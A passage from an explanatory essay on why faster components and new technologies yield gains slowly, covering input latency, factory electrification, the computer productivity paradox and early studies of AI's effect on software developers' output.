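The fit is close, although four rounded measurements from one machine cannot establish a general rule. Even at the common rate of 60 Hz, over half of the delay came from waiting for frames. The remaining 36 milliseconds included the delays from the keyboard and all the software, plus the time the screen took to change colour. If the keyboard was typical, it accounted for most of those 36 milliseconds, and a faster processor could have saved only a few.

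Even without a queue, a finished frame must wait for the next refresh. *Just How Much Faster Are the GNOME 46 Terminals?* (a test of Linux terminals) shows one program's response times varying by 7 to 8 milliseconds from one keypress to the next, about the length of one refresh on the 144 Hz monitor used. The variation depended mostly on whether a frame happened to be finished just before or just after a refresh. In *My side quest measuring input latency with VK_EXT_present_timing* (2026), the graphics chip finished its work an average of 6.5 milliseconds before the frame reached the screen, even in a mode meant to avoid a queue.

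Because of these fixed deadlines, a small speedup in software usually makes no difference the user can see. If a programmer saves one millisecond on a 60 Hz display, about 94% of keypresses will appear exactly when they would have anyway. The other 6% will catch an earlier refresh and appear a whole frame sooner, so the average improvement is still one millisecond.

Monitors differ in delay more than many programs do. *Measuring keyboard-to-photon latency with a light sensor* describes a homemade device that sends a keypress and times how long the screen takes to change. With the same text editor, the delay near the top of the screen was 35 milliseconds on a Dell monitor and 65 on an HP one. Seven text editors tested on the Dell monitor with a simple file differed by only about 15 milliseconds. Replacing the HP monitor with the Dell would therefore have reduced the delay more than switching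 to the fastest editor.

### Why faster parts did not solve the problem

Patterson's general rule is that latency improves by a factor of no more than 1.2 to 1.4 in the time throughput takes to double. After ten doublings, a component can do about 1,000 times as much work per second but responds only 6 to 29 times faster. Memory latency has improved especially slowly. According to Larus, access time improved by about 7% a year, while the gap between processors and memory grew by 30% to 40% a year. At 7% a year, memory responds about four times faster after twenty years, which matches the improvement Patterson found between 1980 and 2000.

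Some of the reasons are technical. Spinning a disk faster improves both latency and throughput, but packing data more densely onto it improves only throughput. The operating system's fixed overhead also matters more for very short messages, such as keypresses, than for long ones.

Patterson's rule that latency improves slowly cannot by itself explain why the time between pressing a key and seeing the letter often got longer. Memory in 2000 responded in 52 nanoseconds, so a processor could fetch about 19,000 items from it, one after another, in a millisecond. The components were fast enough, and most of the added delay came from how engineers had connected them. The rule does explain why buying a newer processor, with its much higher throughput, did so little to remove that delay.

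### Makers improve what reviewers measure

Patterson also argued that manufacturers spend more on improving throughput because it is easier to sell than latency. "10 gigabit" sounds better on a box than "10 microseconds", because buyers assume that a bigger number is better.

Luu found the same thing in products that people buy for their speed. Makers often advertise that their gaming keyboards report to the computer 1,000 times a second instead of 125. This saves 3.5 milliseconds on average, but the two gaming models Luu tested took 35 and 50 milliseconds, while an ordinary Apple keyboard took 15. Luu's monitor, sold as changing colour in 1 millisecond, took about 10. Designers of phone chips told Luu that they relied on standard processor tests, including one from 1984, and these don't measure how quickly a phone responds to touch.

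Measuring latency could also help reduce it. Public tests of terminals used to focus on how much text they could display per second, a speed few users need. After Luu published measurements of terminal latency, some developers found delays they could remove. In a 2022 update to *Keyboard latency*, Luu reported that makers of gaming keyboards and mice had started to discuss latency and release faster devices. The review site RTINGS now tests latency, and in *A Rapid Trigger Keyboard Could Help You Win* it found that three gaming keyboards each took less than 10 milliseconds to report a key's release. That test leaves out most of the key's travel, so its results are not directly comparable with Luu's.

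### How some devices became quick again

Luu also filmed phones and tablets to time how long a page took to start scrolling after a finger moved. The eight iPhones took 70 to 90 milliseconds, and the Android phones took 110 or more. A 2009 iPhone responded sooner than Google's 2017 phone. An iPad Pro with a stylus took 30 milliseconds, the same time the Apple IIe took to show a typed letter.

Apple designs the chip, the device and the operating system, so it can coordinate changes across all three. Most Android phones combine parts and software from several companies, none of which controls the whole path from finger to screen. But apps also affect the delay, and even Apple does not control them. In Ink & Switch's stylus tests, the delay ranged from 20 to 35 milliseconds on an iPad Pro and from 25 to 60 on Microsoft's Surface Pro, depending on the app.

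Apple made the iPad Pro respond quickly without simplifying the machine. It checks for a stylus 240 times a second, four times the usual rate for a touchscreen, and Apple's engineers had to remove unnecessary queues from complicated software. Luu concludes that reducing delays caused by complexity usually takes more complexity. A simpler machine can also respond quickly, if the user is willing to give up modern software. Borchers measured delays of 0 to 20 milliseconds on the Spectrum Next, a recent recreation of the 1982 Spectrum, with an original joystick and an old television.

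By 2026 the best computers responded faster than those of the 1980s. It's FOSS's *Turns Out Wayland Isn't the Input Lag Disaster Everyone Says it is* reports on tests by Marco Nett, who sent artificial mouse clicks to a gaming computer with a 500 Hz screen. In the eight main set-ups, the screen typically changed 4.2 to 4.9 milliseconds after the click. No single company had designed the whole system, but Nett had chosen the parts and measured them together. Running the game through a compatibility layer for older programs added 3.1 milliseconds, more than all the other options he tested combined. Even with a keyboard that added 10 milliseconds, a machine like this would respond in about half the time of the Apple IIe, ignoring small differences in method.

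More ordinary equipment has improved less. Late Mate's *Update 003* (2024), from a team developing a latency tester, found an average delay of 43 milliseconds for a fast terminal on a Dell monitor, excluding the physical keyboard. Adding the median keyboard delay from Luu's tests would bring the total to about 73 milliseconds, more than twice the Apple IIe's. A MacBook Pro that refreshed its screen twice as often was only 5 to 10 milliseconds quicker. None of these newer tests covers a broad sample of office computers, so it is hard to say how typical their results are.

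### When waiting takes longer than the work

Delays in displaying letters probably do not slow typists much. Someone typing 60 words a minute presses about five keys a second without waiting for each letter to appear, so a delay of 200 milliseconds makes the text appear later but at the same rate. People do notice much shorter delays, and Ink & Switch suggests that typing starts to feel slow below 100 milliseconds. Delays waste more time when people need one result before they can take the next step, as when they search for a page, open it and follow a link.

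The same is true of work that passes between people. Suppose an expense claim goes through five departments, each of which needs 20 minutes to process it but checks its inbox once in an eight-hour day. The claim waits four working hours in each inbox on average, so it takes 20 hours of waiting and 100 minutes of work. Software that made the work ten times faster would cut the total only from 21 hours 40 minutes to 20 hours 10 minutes, as Amdahl's law predicts. Checking each inbox twice a day instead, with no new software, would cut the total to 11 hours 40 minutes. Similarly, code that an AI tool writes in minutes can wait days for a human reviewer.

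Once the work in any multi-step process is fast, most of the remaining time goes to waiting and handoffs. Speeding up the process further then depends on checking for new work more often, keeping queues short or removing steps. These changes have drawbacks because the waits often serve a purpose. Queuing frames keeps motion on a screen smooth, and handling expense claims in batches spares a department constant interruptions. The department may also gain little from changing its routine, since faster processing mainly benefits the employee waiting for the money.

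## Why did organisations take so long to benefit from electric motors and computers?

An expense claim that passes through five departments can wait in five inboxes. Large organisations have many more places for work to wait, because the number of people who may need to consult each other grows much faster than the number of staff. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system for its System/360 computers in the 1960s, described this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). In a team of n people, each person can pair up with n−1 others. Multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice, so

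number of pairs = n(n−1)/2

A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people and a team of fifty contains 1,225, so five times the staff makes 27 times as many pairs. If each pair needed ten minutes a week to keep its work consistent, each person would spend an hour and a half a week on this in the team of ten and more than eight hours in the team of fifty. In a team of 241, it would take the entire 40-hour week.

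Managers avoid this by dividing people into groups. Five teams of ten, each with a leader, have 225 pairs inside the teams and ten among the leaders, or 235 in all. But a question from one team to another now has to go through two leaders and may wait for both of them.

The historian C. Northcote Parkinson gave a less flattering account of overhead in The Economist in 1955, claiming that work expands to fill the time available. Between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships in Britain's navy fell from 62 to 20, while the number of officials at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, rose from 2,000 to 3,569. Parkinson argued that officials like having subordinates and make work for each other. The essay was satire, and one hand-picked case is weak evidence. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) applied the idea to computers,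 suggesting that preparing for a computer-assisted task may fill the time the task used to take. David, an economic historian, doubted that this was the average experience, but pointed out that few organisations measured how long such tasks took.

### Did electronic records save doctors time?

Medicine is an exception, because researchers have observed and timed doctors at work. Pizziferri and colleagues, in *Primary care physician time utilization before and after implementation of an electronic health record* (2005), timed 20 doctors before and after their clinics gave up paper charts. The average time per patient during clinic sessions went from 27.6 minutes to 27.1, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In a survey, only 29% of the doctors who replied thought that writing notes electronically took no longer than writing them on paper.

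Later studies found that doctors spent much of the day at the screen. *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016) observed 57 American doctors for 430 hours. They spent 27% of their working day face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. Those who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of such work each night. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt et al., 2017) used computer logs to track 142 family doctors in Wisconsin, who spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour day in the record system. About a quarter of those 5.9 hours went on managing their inboxes. Neither study compared electronic records with paper, so they don't show how much of this work the software created.

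*Assessment of Electronic Health Record Use Between US and Non-US Health Systems* (Holmgren et al., 2021) compared clinicians who all used electronic health record software from the same company. Those in the US spent 90 minutes a day actively using it and received about 34 messages a day, compared with 59 minutes and 13 messages elsewhere. The software alone cannot explain this gap, though differences in staffing may explain part of it.

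Brooks's reasoning fits the doctor's inbox fairly well. An electronic record connects a doctor to pharmacists, laboratories, insurers and patients, who can all now send messages with almost no effort. Parkinson's law fits less well, because doctors who finish their notes at night have no spare time to fill. Much of the extra work comes from people outside the consulting room who want documentation for billing, quality reports or legal protection. The extra work absorbs the gain, though some of it is useful because any doctor in the system can read the notes immediately.

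### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Factory owners who adopted electricity waited decades for most of the gain. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned a steel shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shaft. The entire system turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room or even the factory.

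The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing with David's estimate for the electric share in 1889. Output per hour of labour and output per unit of capital (buildings, machinery and stocks) both start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | well under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
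| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour nearly doubled in the 40 years to 1919, but output per unit of capital halved. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, was therefore slow. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. In that decade, factories increased their output by 64% with 5% fewer hours of labour and only 8% more capital.

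At first, factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. In 1895 a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old system of belts and shafts. Some owners then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. This let a factory switch off one group while the others ran, and it typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving on energy reduced total costs by less than 1%.

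The larger gain came from "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. Without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Cranes could travel through the space where the belts had been. Machines ran at steadier speeds, a breakdown stopped only one machine, and owners could extend a building without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were enthusiasts reporting to other engineers, so the figures probably overstate the gains. Even so, savings on power could not have produced gains of that size, because driving the machinery accounted for perhaps 5% of total cost.

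### Why owners waited

An owner with a working steam-powered factory often had good reason to keep it. Suppose a new electric factory can make a product for $80 in running costs plus $15 to cover the building and equipment, while a new steam factory would need $90 in running costs plus the same $15. Anyone building a new factory will choose electricity, at $95 instead of $105. But an owner who has already paid for a steam factory compares the full $95 with the $90 it costs to keep the old one running, and keeps it until it wears out. David and Wright attribute much of the slow adoption before the 1920s to this calculation.

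Suitable equipment was also slow to appear. In 1901 manufacturers did not generally build machine tools to connect directly to a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Unit drive also needed far more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much as driving the same machines in a group, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

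Cheap power also came late. In 1909 factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity and generated the rest themselves. The purchased share rose to 57% by 1919, after utilities had built larger stations with steam turbines and spread the cost over more customers. The Detroit Edison Company announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and send engineers to install them without charge. Devine explains that such services were useful because installing unit drive did not by itself make a factory more productive, and somebody had to work out how to use it well.

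David made this history famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which used it to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose factories producing a share D of all output have switched to a method that lowers costs by a fraction c. Average cost is then 1 − cD, and the switch adds to productivity at a yearly rate of

c × (yearly rise in D) / (1 − cD)

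If the method spreads along the usual S-shaped curve, D rises fastest at 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later, because the denominator keeps shrinking as D grows. For a method that saves 20%, the peak comes when D is 53%. When D is 5%, the yearly boost is only about a sixth of its peak.

This arithmetic explains the weak results in 1899 but not those in 1909. By then a quarter of output had been converted, so the boost should have been about 70% of its peak, yet TFP was still growing slowly. This was probably because the early motors, most of which turned shafts, saved much less than later ones. A forecaster who relied on the number of motors would have expected the gains too early.

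### How much of the 1920s surge was electricity?

As American factories electrified after the First World War, their labour supply also changed. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wage, adjusted for prices, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers for longer, just as the new factories made reliable workers more valuable. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests that the causes affected manufacturing as a whole.

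*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electricity accounts for a quarter to a half of manufacturing's TFP growth in that decade. This would still be one of the largest effects economists have traced to a single technology, but at least half of the growth would have had other causes.

National totals cannot show whether the factories that electrified were the ones that improved. Damron therefore collected factory records from North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that switched increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not, even after Damron allowed for lasting differences between mills. The gains did not come from night shifts or better products, and extra machinery and energy explain relatively little of the rise in output per worker. Better layouts remain a plausible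 explanation, but the state did not ask factories how they had arranged their machines.

Damron also found that steam-powered factories were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, whose owners had more money tied up in the old system. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise the money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant made electrification more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres. Many owners who wanted electricity evidently could not get it or afford the conversion.

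*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) goes further in revising the familiar story of a long delay. It compared industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. Near the plants, the energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, labour productivity in a fairly energy-intensive industry, relative to a less energy-intensive one, had grown about 10% more near the plants than farther away. These industries also changed their mix of workers and invested more in machinery within ten years of electricity's arrival. When the paper compared industries without regard to location, the long delay reappeared.

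This evidence suggests that much of the national delay was a wait for cheap power, and that factories could reorganise quickly once they had a reason to. Some delay remained, however. A relative gain of 10% over two decades is modest compared with the 72% rise in output per hour in the 1920s, and because it is measured per worker, it includes the effect of extra machinery. The two accounts are compatible if a minority of well-placed factories gained early and most gained after 1919.

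### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972. By David's account, it grew by about 1.3% a year from 1972 to 1988 and by only 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. Total factor productivity grew by just 0.11% a year in that last period.

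One explanation was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. David cites the economist Daniel Sichel's estimates that, from 1987 to 1993, computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and software 0.7%. Businesses increased their stock of hardware by about 17% a year and of software by 15%. Multiplying each income share by the growth rate of the stock and adding the results gives a contribution of about 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth, which is useful but not enough to offset a slowdown of two points.

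David accepted this arithmetic but thought it did not explain why computers were not producing larger gains. In the 1970s some firms had bought machines designed for a single job, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers, which replaced them in the 1980s, could do far more, but users had to adapt them to each task. Firms used them first for whatever required the least reorganisation. Many firms also kept their mainframes and used personal computers partly as terminals for them. David compared this with factories that had added electric motors while keeping their shafts and belts, and so paid for two systems.

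Some businesses benefited early. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares manufacturing industries that invested heavily in computers with those that did not. Before 1973, output per hour grew slightly more slowly in the industries that invested heavily, at 2.8% a year against 3.1%. Between 1990 and 1996, it grew by 5.7% a year in those industries and 2.6% in the others. The gains therefore appeared in parts of manufacturing before they appeared nationally. But the industries that invested heavily had bought enormous amounts of equipment, and giving workers more equipment raises output per hour even if nobody uses it better.

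American productivity growth surged in the second half of the 1990s. Output per hour grew roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, calls this the only burst of growth since American productivity slowed in the 1970s. In the 2010s growth was about 1.5% a year, half the 1995 to 2004 rate, according to EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Other rich countries slowed as well. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk to Australian economists, reported slower growth after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries.

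American output per hour grew by 3% a year instead of 1.5% for nine years, which left it about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the country kept that gain when growth slowed. But the surge was short compared with the one that followed electrification, which David and Wright saw as the start of a period of high growth lasting into the 1970s. In 1999 they saw signs that computers might bring another such period. They were right that faster growth was possible, but the surge ended about five years later.

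Measurement errors may account for part of the paradox. David gives the example of airlines that began taking telephone bookings 24 hours a day. Customers benefited, but statisticians recorded no extra output. However, such errors can explain a slowdown only if they grow. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year before and after 1973, true growth is higher than recorded in both periods but still falls by the same amount.

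### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes a measurement error that changes over time. A firm that buys computers also has to retrain staff, clean up its data and redesign how people work. This complementary investment can be expensive, but national accounts mostly leave it out because it produces nothing that statisticians can easily count.

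Suppose a firm has 100 employees and makes $10 million of goods a year. In the first year of a computer project, ten employees stop making goods and redesign the firm's processes. The firm now makes $9 million of goods with the same number of staff, so its measured productivity drops by 10%. But it has also produced a new way of working, worth $1 million if we value it at cost, so its true productivity has not changed.

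The next year all 100 employees return to making goods and produce $10.6 million worth using the better processes. Measured productivity is 6% higher than at the start, but this ignores the processes themselves, which are an asset that nobody counted. If wear and a normal return on that asset come to $250,000 a year, the firm's inputs have grown too, and true productivity is only about 3.4% higher. Measured productivity first falls below the true figure and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a letter J.

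Across an economy, firms start such projects at different times, so measured productivity depends on whether new hidden investment outweighs the returns on earlier hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed, after adjusting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software. That gap in the level of TFP built up over time. Spread evenly over the 30 years after Solow's remark, it would amount to about half a percentage point of growth a year.

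The estimate depends on the value of assets that nobody observes directly, which the researchers infer from the stock market. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, and this gap is larger for companies with more computers, the researchers attribute it to hidden investments that go with computers. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so the true figure could be quite different from 15.9%.

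The J-curve is also difficult to use as a forecast. A firm that spends a year on a useless reorganisation shows the same early fall in productivity as a firm that spends it on a valuable one. David had warned that firms adopting a new technology put money into changes that fail as well as changes that pay off. Weak early results are therefore compatible with a later surge but are not evidence that one is coming.

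### Have the delays become shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long after invention 15 technologies were adopted in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. The average delay was 45 years. Delays varied widely but were shorter for newer technologies, falling from more than a century for steamships to less than two decades for personal computers. Records often begin only after a technology has reached a country, so they estimated its arrival date from the shape of its later growth.

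Most of the delay that mattered for productivity came after adoption had begun, since a technology can arrive early without being heavily used. Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), found that over two centuries the delay between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies had shrunk, while the gap in how intensively they used them had widened. American factories had their first electric motors in about 1883, within a year or so of Edison's first sales of power, but took another 36 years to get half of their power from motors.

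Computers spread faster than electric motors in the United States by one measure, but at almost the same rate by another. David calculated that electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Computers took about 18 years, from 1979 to 1997, to make the same advance as a share of the services that businesses get from their equipment. But the computer figure includes improvements in quality, whereas the motor figure measures only horsepower. When David instead looked at the motors that drove individual tools and machinery, he found that their share grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, against 26.4% for computers. He warned that such a close match was probably a coincidence.

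A handful of cases cannot establish how long the next delay will be. Economists usually name steam, electricity and computers as the technologies that changed most of the economy, and their delays had different causes. According to Devine, steam engines did not require owners to redesign their factories the way electricity did. Steam still spread slowly, and Damron cites research that attributes this to the money owners had already put into water power. The supply of power also mattered. Fiszbein and colleagues cite David and Wright's argument that productivity grew more slowly in Britain than in America in the 1920s because cheap electricity was less available in Britain's industrial districts.

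Another problem is that economic historians study technologies that eventually succeeded, because those left a long record of use. A technology that disappointed people for 20 years and was then forgotten is left out of the averages, so the record overstates how often patience was rewarded. It may also exaggerate the typical delay, because inventions that bring quick benefits don't prompt research into a productivity paradox. Electric lighting, for example, gave factories a cleaner and safer replacement for gas without requiring them to move their machines.

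## How much of AI's capability has reached output so far?

In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Electric motors spread through American factories far more slowly. But the count doesn't distinguish a programmer who hands most of the day's work to AI from someone who asks for a recipe once a week.

### How much of their work do people do with AI?

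Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using AI tools by late 2024, according to a review of the evidence by Fruits and Stout (2026), *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet had at the same stage. This comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because a household in the 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, whereas people could open a chatbot for free on a phone or computer they already owned. Many people will try a free tool without using it much. In August 2024, as mentioned earlier, AI assisted at most 3.5% of American work hours.

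Use inside companies is also shallow. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, reports that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a National Bureau of Economic Research paper of February 2026. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at work at all. Even if AI doubled what an executive achieved in those 1.5 hours, output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%.

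Software developers rely on AI far more. Over 70% of them used it every day in 2026, according to a figure cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). At the company the paper studied, AI was writing about 90% of proposed code changes by April of that year. Software development also leaves detailed records of who changed what and when, so most of the good evidence on AI and output comes from that field.

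### Do developers know how much faster AI makes them?

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced developers between February and June 2025. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, sixteen developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. This prevented developers from using AI only on the easy tasks, which would have made it seem more helpful than it was.

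Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Afterward, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of roughly 40 percentage points. One plausible reason is that people remember effort better than time. AI can make a task feel easier even when writing the request, waiting for the answer and correcting it take longer than doing the work by hand.

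The trial was small, and its developers already knew their projects well, which left AI less to contribute. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports keeping some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large, open-ended ones where AI might have helped more.

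METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was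 hard to record how long each task took.

A reanalysis of the same data gives some idea of how much the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore pick out the more promising tasks to some extent, and the average would have been higher if they had submitted all of those promising tasks. But even 12% is far below what developers usually report.

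METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, but that it raised the value of what they produced by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question.

People can honestly give different answers about how much AI helps them, depending on whether they measure speed or value. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week and spends four of them using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The other 36 hours go on the usual work, without AI. All of this would have taken 76 hours by hand, so the researcher is 1.9 times as fast. But the researcher wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI. If it is worth as much as eight hours of the usual work, the week produced as much value as 44 hours of that work, or 1.1 times as much as a week without AI.

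Even the lower answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. METR's staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gain.

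### A company that doubled its code

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. He et al. obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

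The company got there in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

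That leaves a further factor of about 1.43 from changes that affected the whole company at once. These may include pressure to meet the target, but also better AI models and automatic reviewers, so AI's true contribution could be larger than 1.46. It could also be smaller. Two alternative methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more.

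Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to raise the count their boss was tracking, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also grew at least as fast as routine maintenance. People worked on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks do not measure how useful the extra code was. The company's spending on AI tools per pull request also rose more than tenfold.

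Developers who started using AI produced 44% more pull requests in code collections created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's weak results among developers working on mature projects. Banks, insurers and government departments may also see smaller gains, because many of them depend on software much older than this company's.

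This setting was close to ideal for AI, with no limit on each developer's AI spending, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry at the time.

### What happened to the reviewers?

Pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, because more developers contributed and each produced more. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If each reviewer had kept the same workload, and people had still reviewed the same share of changes, pull requests could have grown only 1.5-fold too.

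The company made up the difference with less careful human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. A hopeful reading is that much of the old reviewing had caught few serious errors, and the company removed a slow step it no longer needed, as factory owners did when they took down their shafts and belts. But reversals are a crude measure, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and thought bad enough to undo, and the newest code had been in use for only weeks when the study ended. Review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and the loss of that knowledge may not become clear until something breaks.

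AI reviewers have not removed the problem elsewhere either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices (2026)*, which combines a survey of developers with interviews, reports that only 1% had no experience of AI review. Most (79%) used AI to understand a change or guide their own review, while between 13% and 23% let it write review comments by itself. The interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too many pull requests, but the survey does not support the idea that AI review then makes the volume manageable. These are correlations, however, and the teams with the most pull requests might have been worse off without AI review.

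### From more code to more software

More pull requests are useful to customers only if they lead to better products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows how much more developers produced at each stage after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

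| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The fall from 17.3 to 2.8 is probably weak evidence of lost output, since AI can write several lines where a person would have written one. The fall from 2.5 to 1.3 is better evidence. Somebody has to check that the changes work together, decide that a version is ready, and publish it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below one means that extra code achieves little without extra human work at the next stage.

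However, counting releases may exaggerate the loss. With 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases, the average release would contain nearly twice as many changes. A team that releases on a fixed monthly schedule would show no increase in releases, however much it improved each one.

The researchers therefore also looked at whether anyone used the resulting software on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores, mildly in Google's and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, judging by ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

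Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. The difference matters for forecasts because only good apps would produce a gain once people found them. Demand may also be limited, since people have only so many hours to spend on their phones and a new game mostly takes time from another game.

The study's main weakness is that developers chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so just as they started a busy period. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched people on their activity in the previous 12 weeks, and their method found no such effect for coding tools without AI. They also had little information about private software. Companies write a great deal of code for their own use that never appears in an app store, so these results would miss any benefits from it.

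### Evidence from other kinds of work

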